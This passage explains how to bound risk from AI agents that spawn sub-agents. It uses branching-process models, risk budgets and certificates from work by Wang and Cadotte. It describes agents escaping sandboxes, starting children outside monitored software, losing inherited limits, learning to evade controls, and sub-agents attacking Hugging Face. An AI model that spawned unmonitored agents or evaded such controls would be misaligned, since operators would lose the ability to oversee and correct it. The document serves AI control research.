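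The bound also holds when the tree's shape depends on what the agents find, because the governor sets each charge before the action, using everything known by then. An agent can start ten thousand sandboxed children without affecting the bound. Parents can also divide a risk budget among their children, as they can a money budget, provided that a parent's own charges plus the amounts it hands down don't exceed its budget.

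The authority reproduction number helps with planning but can't replace the running balance. If each agent with authority adds 1% risk and the budget is 5%, then at ms = 0.8 the average tree has five such agents and uses the whole budget. But if the number of children is Poisson, about 21% of trees would have more than five, and the governor has to stop those at the limit.

The timing of the charge matters because most sandboxed work never leads to an irreversible action. Wang simulated 200,000 cases in which a parent generates several candidate solutions and acts on the one with the best score. With a budget of 5% and a charge of 1%, charging for every candidate limited the parent to five. Charging only for the candidate it acted on removed that limit, and the best number was 14, with results 5.75% better. The gap is partly due to the rule chosen for comparison, which would do better if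 it returned the charge for discarded candidates.

The charge for an action is final once the action begins, and a retry needs a new charge. This avoids the refund problem in Zhu and Wang's payment example. A request that a human approves still goes through the governor and needs a certificate and a charge. A permission that lasts for a whole session needs a certificate that covers every use of it, so extending such a permission to all the agents in a tree would require a very large charge.

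### Certificates and sandboxes in practice

Wang's guarantee assumes valid certificates but provides no method for producing them. With testing alone, it would take about 300 trials without any harm to show with 95% confidence that an action causes harm at most 1% of the time, and about 30,000 to show that it does so at most 0.01% of the time. The trials would also have to resemble real use, including any attempts to trick the agent.

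A certificate that is right on average can still be wrong for the actions an agent selects. In Wang's example, half of the candidate actions are harmless and half have a risk of 2r, so the average risk is r. If parents tend to pass on the difficult or suspicious cases, the actions that reach the governor have a risk of 2r. A budget of 5% would then allow a risk of up to 10%, while the governor recorded that it had stayed within the limit. A valid certificate has to account for why the parent chose that action.

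The sandbox must also contain agents reliably, because sandboxed agents don't count against the risk budget. If each of 10,000 sandboxed agents has a one in 100,000 chance of escaping and causing harm, their combined risk is almost 10%, nearly twice the 5% budget. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also meant to be working in isolation. Spawning freely in a sandbox therefore makes sense only if each agent's chance of escape is tiny compared with the budget divided by the number of agents. Even in a perfect sandbox, computing would still cost money, so it needs a separate quota.

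All of Wang's numerical results come from equations and simulated candidates, without a language model, so they don't show how much useful work a governor would block or how often its certificates would be wrong. Wang suggests measuring these in disposable coding environments and simulated banking tasks. The tests would compare the scheme with unrestricted spawning and with a charge for every new child, using the same amount of compute for each.

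## Modelling children that spawn differently from their parents

An inheritance rule determines what a parent gives its child, but the child may still spawn more or less than its parent. A coordinator's children may be workers that rarely delegate. A parent may also edit the instructions it passes on, or start a child in a setting with weaker limits. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists what self-modifying agents can durably change: the model's weights, its memory and prompts, its tools, and the workflow that connects them. If children inherit such changes, a change in one agent's spawning can reach all its descendants, and a single offspring mean, m, no longer describes the tree.

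### The mean matrix

A branching process with several types gives each type of agent its own offspring distribution. The averages form a table called the mean matrix, with a row for each type of parent and a column for each type of child. An operator can estimate a row from a log by taking the finished parents of one type, counting their children of each type, and dividing by the number of parents. Here is an invented example:

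| Parent | Coordinators started | Workers started |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.5 | 3 |
| Worker | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A coordinator starts 3.5 children on average, but most of them are workers, which start few of their own. If the root is a coordinator, the expected sizes of the next five generations are 3.5, 2.65, 2.56, 2.32 and 2.13. The expected size soon shrinks by about 8% per generation, whatever the initial mix of types. This factor of 0.92 is the largest eigenvalue of the mean matrix, written λ, and it replaces m as the number to compare with one.

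For two types, let a and d be the average numbers of children of the parent's own type, and b and c the average numbers of the other type. Then

λ = ½ × [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)].

The product bc is the average number of grandchildren of its own type that an agent has through children of the other type. Here it is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, because a coordinator starts 3 workers on average and a worker starts 0.1 coordinators. If workers started 0.2 coordinators each, λ would rise to 1.14 and the population would grow, even though an average worker would still have only 0.4 children. The threshold for growth is about 0.13 coordinators per worker, so whether the tree can last depends on the rarest kind of spawn in the table.

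When every type can start every other type, the root's type doesn't affect whether survival is possible. According to *Branching Processes*, extinction is certain if λ is one or less, and a tree can survive if λ is above one. In that second case, the chance of survival still depends on the root's type.

Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, describes two types of agent whose growth an analyst could easily miss. Each agent starts an average of 0.75 children of its own type and 0.5 of the other. That makes 1.25 children in all, and λ is also 1.25, so the population grows by 25% per generation. An analyst who counted only children of the parent's own type would get 0.75 for both types and wrongly expect both to die out. A test that started with one type alone would reveal the growth, because that type soon produces the other.

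Testing one type alone does fail in another of Cadotte's examples. Each agent has children only of its own type, but it has more of them when the other type is common, perhaps because one type supplies login credentials and the other supplies storage. If the other type's abundance is x, an agent's mean is

0.75 + 0.75 × x/(1 + x).

The mean is 0.75 when the other type is absent and exceeds one when x is above 0.5. Cadotte simulated this, counting 256 agents as one unit of abundance. When one type started alone with 256 agents, about 3% of that number remained after 12 generations, and the population grew in none of the 32 runs. When both types started with 256 agents, both grew in all 32 runs, to almost 20 times their original size on average.

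Growth depends on the total starting number, as it does when identical agents cooperate, but also on the balance between the types. In Cadotte's calculations, a population with starting abundances of 1 and 0.25 declined slightly for seven generations and then grew explosively. One with abundances of 2 and 0.10 went extinct, despite the larger total.

### A rare inherited change

Suppose compliant agents follow a limit that keeps their mean at 0.9 children. One in 100 of their children does not receive the limit, for example because its parent left a line out of the instructions. Agents without the limit average 1.5 children, as in the running example, and all their descendants lack it too. These figures, and those calculated from them below, are illustrations.

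| Parent | Compliant children | Unlimited children |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.009 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

Because no unlimited agent has compliant children, the eigenvalues are simply the two numbers on the diagonal, 0.891 and 1.5. The largest is 1.5, but most trees never grow at that rate, because they end before any child loses the limit. To find the chance that a tree lasts, we need one extinction equation for each type. With Poisson numbers of children, the equations are

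q(unlimited) = e^(1.5 × (q(unlimited) − 1)),

q(compliant) = e^(0.891 × (q(compliant) − 1) + 0.009 × (q(unlimited) − 1)).

The solutions are 0.417 and 0.9596, so one compliant root has about a 4% chance of starting a lasting tree. With 100 independent roots, the chance of at least one lasting tree is 1 − 0.9596¹⁰⁰, or 98%.

The 4% can be roughly derived from averages. A compliant root leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.2, compliant agents, including itself. Together they have an average of 0.083 unlimited children, each of which founds a lasting line with probability 0.58, so each root produces an average of 0.048 lasting lines. The probability of at least one lasting line is slightly lower, because a large tree can contain several.

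The next table gives the expected number of agents in each generation for 100 compliant roots.

| Generation | Compliant | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 56 | 10 |
| 10 | 32 | 85 |
| 15 | 18 | 647 |
| 20 | 10 | 4,914 |

The expected total falls until generation 6 and then rises. If each generation takes 10 minutes, an operator who watched only the number of agents would see it fall for the first hour, as expected in a subcritical system. Counting the agents running without the limit would give an earlier warning.

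A careless edit to an agent's instructions can remove a limit written there. If the surrounding software enforces the limit, it survives any edit to the instructions, but a child started outside that software would still escape it.

### Escape by mutation in biology

Biologists face the same problem when an animal virus infects people. If each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, the outbreak dies out, unless the virus first mutates into a form that spreads better. In *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (2003), Antia, Regoes and colleagues studied how such adaptation affects the chance of an epidemic. Each human infection gives the virus another chance to mutate, so a higher average number of new cases per infection makes an epidemic more likely, even while that average is below one.

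The same is true of agents. In the example, lowering the compliant mean from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the chance that one root founds a lasting tree from 4.0% to 0.57%. Making the loss of the limit ten times rarer reduces the chance to 0.51%. Even then, 100 roots have about a 40% chance of founding at least one lasting tree.

Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2003), in *Evolutionary dynamics of escape from biomedical intervention*, asked how likely a varied population of viruses, bacteria or cancer cells is to survive a treatment that could wipe it out. In *Evolutionary dynamics of invasion and escape* (2004), they treated escaping a drug and invading a new host as one problem, in which a population that can't sustain itself has to acquire the right mutations before it dies out. They modelled this problem as a branching process with several types.

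A virus may need two mutations if its host has two defences. *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* models this case and assumes that both mutations rarely happen at once. Suppose an agent's mean rises to 1.5 only after its line has lost two separate limits, and a child has a 1% chance of losing each. One root then has a 0.64% chance of founding a lasting tree. The second limit makes this about six times less likely, rather than 100 times, because an agent that has lost one limit still has about eight descendants on average, any of which can lose the other. If both limits are in the same instruction file and one edit can delete them, the second limit may add almost no protection.

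More frequent changes can make escape less likely. Loverdo and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Evolutionary invasion and escape in the presence of deleterious mutations*, point out that most mutations are harmful. Careless edits to an agent's instructions probably are too. Suppose that 1% of children lose the limit and another 19% receive instructions so garbled that they can't spawn. The garbling lowers the chance of a lasting tree from 4.0% to about 1.0%. If both rates double, 38% of children can't spawn, so unlimited agents average only 1.5 × 0.62 = 0.93 children that can, and every tree dies out.

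A defence that responds to the whole population can also stop an escape early. Hartfield and Alizon modelled a strain that is certain to die out but can mutate into a fitter one in *Within-Host Stochastic Emergence Dynamics of Immune-Escape Mutants* (2015). The immune response to all the pathogens together can eliminate the fitter strain while it is still rare. For agents, the nearest equivalent is software that refuses more spawn requests as the total number of agents rises. That would help only if the population was already large when the first child lost its limit.

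### An authorised population that feeds an unauthorised one

In the limit example, a shrinking population produces a growing one. Cadotte considers the reverse, where a growing population of authorised agents keeps producing unauthorised agents that would die out without new arrivals. For example, a small share of agents might start children outside the permitted software, where monitoring removes most of them before they spawn.

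Let H(t) be the number of authorised agents in generation t, and U(t) the number of unauthorised ones. Each authorised agent has a authorised children and c unauthorised ones on average, and each unauthorised agent has b unauthorised children. The expected numbers follow

H(t + 1) = a × H(t),

U(t + 1) = b × U(t) + c × H(t),

where a is above one and b is below one. The solution is

U(t) = U(0) × bᵗ + H(0) × c × (aᵗ − bᵗ)/(a − b).

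The contribution of any unauthorised agents present at the start, U(0) × bᵗ, shrinks towards zero. The rest of the unauthorised population grows in proportion to aᵗ, as fast as the authorised population. The descendants of any single unauthorised agent die out, yet the expected number of unauthorised agents rises without limit.

Suppose a system starts with 100 authorised agents and no unauthorised ones, with a at 1.2, b at 0.5, and c, the rate at which authorised agents produce unauthorised ones, at 0.01. By generation 20 there are about 3,834 authorised agents and 55 unauthorised ones. If better monitoring stopped unauthorised agents from having any children, there would still be 32 unauthorised agents. Halving c instead, with b still at 0.5, would cut the number to about 27. Faster removal can't bring the number of unauthorised agents below the number that authorised agents produce in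 each generation, so the operator of a growing system also has to reduce c.

The same holds when the authorised population is stable. If F unauthorised agents arrive in each generation, their number settles at F/(1 − b), and the cumulative total keeps rising. Cadotte shows that this total stays finite only if the arrivals add up to a finite number. If arrivals fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, for example, the unauthorised population shrinks towards zero, but its cumulative total still grows without limit.

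### Two safe rules that are unsafe in alternation

An operator may change the spawning rules during a run. With a single type of agent, alternating between two rules that each keep m below one is safe, because the product of two numbers below one is also below one. Random variation shared by all agents can likewise be harmful only if m is above one in some generations. With several types, alternating between two rules may be unsafe even if each rule is safe on its own.

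In Cadotte's example, agents work in two pools. Under rule A, each agent in pool 2 starts two children in pool 1, and agents in pool 1 can't spawn. Rule B is the same with the pools swapped. If either rule always applies, the population dies out after at most one generation of children, because the children start in the pool that can't spawn.

If the rules alternate, beginning with A, a single agent in pool 2 starts two children in pool 1. Under rule B, each of them starts two children in pool 2, which makes four, and under rule A those four start eight. The population doubles every generation and passes a trillion by generation 40.

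When spawning rules alternate, an operator has to multiply their mean matrices in the order the rules apply. Here the product has a largest eigenvalue of 4 over two generations, or 2 per generation, even though each rule's own matrix has a largest eigenvalue of zero. That zero indicates safety only if the same rule applies in every generation.

The example depends on unlucky timing. Cadotte also tried 20 random sequences of A and B, and the population died out in all of them. In a less extreme version, where agents in each pool always have at least a few children in both, each rule alone reduces the population by about 45% per generation in the long run, while strict alternation doubles it. Of 20 random sequences, 4 left the population larger after 40 generations than at the start. But a scheduler that sends every new child to the emptier pool could routinely produce the harmful alternation.

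One remedy is to change rules less often. Cadotte proves that in the less extreme version, the population always shrinks in the long run if each rule lasts at least two generations. A more general safeguard is to find one set of weights for the types, such as one point per worker and five per coordinator, so that every allowed rule reduces the expected total points by at least a fixed percentage each generation. That total then shrinks whatever the order of the rules, even if a scheduler picks each rule in response to what the agents have done.

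### Selection without any agent changing

The average behaviour of a population can change because some agents leave more descendants than others. Cadotte considers two types of agent, cautious and risky, that always pass their type on to their children. A cautious agent's child is unauthorised with probability 1%, and a risky agent's child with probability 51%. Risky agents make up 10% of the population at the start and have twice as many children as cautious agents. The operator has certified that the average probability is no more than 11%.

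| Generation | Share of risky agents | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 16.4% |

The ratio of risky to cautious agents doubles each generation, from 1:9 to 2:9 to 4:9, so the average exceeds the ceiling in generation 2 even though no agent has become riskier. If the process continues, almost all agents will be risky and the average will approach 51%.

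The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, gives the size of the shift. If children always inherit their parent's type, the share of a type changes in one generation by the covariance between belonging to that type and the number of children, divided by the average number of children. With one child per cautious agent and two per risky agent, the covariance is 0.09 and the average is 1.1. The share of risky agents therefore rises by 0.09/1.1, or 8.2 percentage points, as in the table. If both types had the same number of children, the covariance would be zero and the certificate would stay valid.

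An average over agents also understates the risk per spawn, because risky agents make twice as many spawns. The average risk per spawn is already 10.1% in generation 0 and exceeds the ceiling in generation 1. To separate the effect of the growing share of risky agents from that of population growth, Cadotte fixed the number of spawns at 10 per generation for eight generations. The expected number of unauthorised children was 4.8 when both types reproduced equally and 22.3 when risky agents had twice as many children.

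A population that has stopped growing can shift in the same way. If refusals hold it at its settling size, agents that try to spawn more often get a growing share of the places, while the total number of agents hardly changes. Chance also matters in a small population. Cadotte calculates that in a population of two agents, one of each type, the risky type takes over with probability 80% and the cautious type with probability 20%.

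### A certificate for expected burden

These failures all come from checking one agent, one type or one rule at a time. Cadotte's main result is a certificate, a set of conditions that together guarantee a limit on the expected burden from unauthorised children. "Burden" can be any cost the operator chooses to count, such as hours of clean-up work. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

expected burden ≤ expected number of spawn attempts × chance that an attempt produces an unauthorised child × burden of each such child.

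The number of attempts is the hardest to bound, because agents create more agents. The certificate bounds it using the weights for which the population's expected weighted total shrinks under every allowed rule. If this total starts at W and is expected to fall to at most a fraction r of its size in each generation, its expected sum over all generations is at most W/(1 − r).

Cadotte's worked example has 100 authorised agents in two pools. Each agent makes one attempt to start a child and then leaves. Under one rule, only agents in pool 1 can have an authorised child, which goes to pool 2. Under the other, only agents in pool 2 can have one, and it goes to pool 1. The scheduler can switch rules at any time, but each attempt produces an authorised child with probability at most 75%, so the expected number of attempts is at most 100/(1 − 0.75) = 400.

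An attempt in pool 1 produces an unauthorised child with probability 1%, and quarantining that child takes four units of work. In pool 2 the probability is 5%, and quarantining takes one unit. The expected work per attempt is therefore 0.04 units in pool 1 and 0.05 in pool 2. Using the larger figure for all 400 attempts limits the expected work for the whole run to 20 units. Combining the higher probability, 5%, with the larger amount of work, four units, would give a limit of 80 units, which is four times higher than it needs to be because no attempt has both.

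The limit of 20 is close to what can happen. If all agents start in pool 2 and the rules alternate so that every generation can spawn, the expected work is 18.3 units. Checking each rule alone would suggest at most 8.75 units, because a fixed rule allows only one generation of children. The certificate also covers work that depends on earlier events. For example, if the first escape requires one extra unit of work to open a case, the limit rises to 21. As with Wang's risk budget, the attempts don't have to be independent.

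The guarantee depends on several assumptions, which an operator would have to justify separately:

- The list of rules is complete. If agents can create children by a route that the model leaves out, the limit doesn't cover those children.
- The probabilities are true upper limits whatever has happened before. If agents learn to evade the controls, the 1% and 5% have to cover the agents that have learned.
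- The cost of an unauthorised child includes its descendants. In the example there are none, because the service quarantines every unauthorised child before it can spawn.
- The authorised population dies out unless new agents come from outside. If the service admits one new agent per generation, the total burden has no limit over an endless run, though the certificate still limits it to about 0.2 units per generation in the long run.

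The limit also applies to the average over many possible runs. With an expected burden of at most 20 units, the chance that a run reaches 100 units could still be as high as 20%. A limit on quarantine work protects people only if the harm they care about comes from unauthorised agents, but authorised agents can do harm too.

If children can inherit changed rules, the conditions have to hold for every rule that any series of changes could produce. In one of Cadotte's examples, authorised agents can create only authorised children under both the original rule and the only rule that one edit can produce, but a second edit allows unauthorised children. Testing only the deployed agent and its immediate variants would miss this.

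### Evidence of inherited differences

Cadotte, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author. Its results are theorems and studies of models, none of which used a language model. Much of the mathematics is standard in population biology and control theory. The theorems follow from their assumptions, but they do not establish whether deployed agents satisfy those assumptions, or whether such agents inherit differences in spawning at all.

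Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that changes can persist. They tested 40 attacks on Hermes, whose agents can revise their own stored skills and memory, and report that all 40 malicious changes persisted. But the researchers planted those changes, and selection requires more than persistence. Agents with a change must also leave more descendants than agents without it, and the descendants must keep the change.

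The simplest sign that agents inherit a tendency to spawn would be that those with many children tend to have children that also spawn heavily. This would be weak evidence, because a parent and child often work on parts of the same hard task. Comparing agents on similar tasks would help, but an experiment would be better. An operator could reset a random half of the children to the original instructions and leave the other half with their inherited instructions. If the two halves then spawned different numbers of children, the inherited instructions would be the cause. Tracking their descendants for several more generations would show whether the difference lasts.

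Such a test needs a log that records each child's instructions, limits and parent. Suppose again that 1% of children lose a limit and average 1.5 children instead of 0.9. An analyst would need about 33 of these agents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which requires a log of roughly 3,300 children. If the log didn't record which children had lost the limit, the analyst could compare only the overall means, and the rise from 0.900 for the roots to 0.906 for their children would be far too small to notice.
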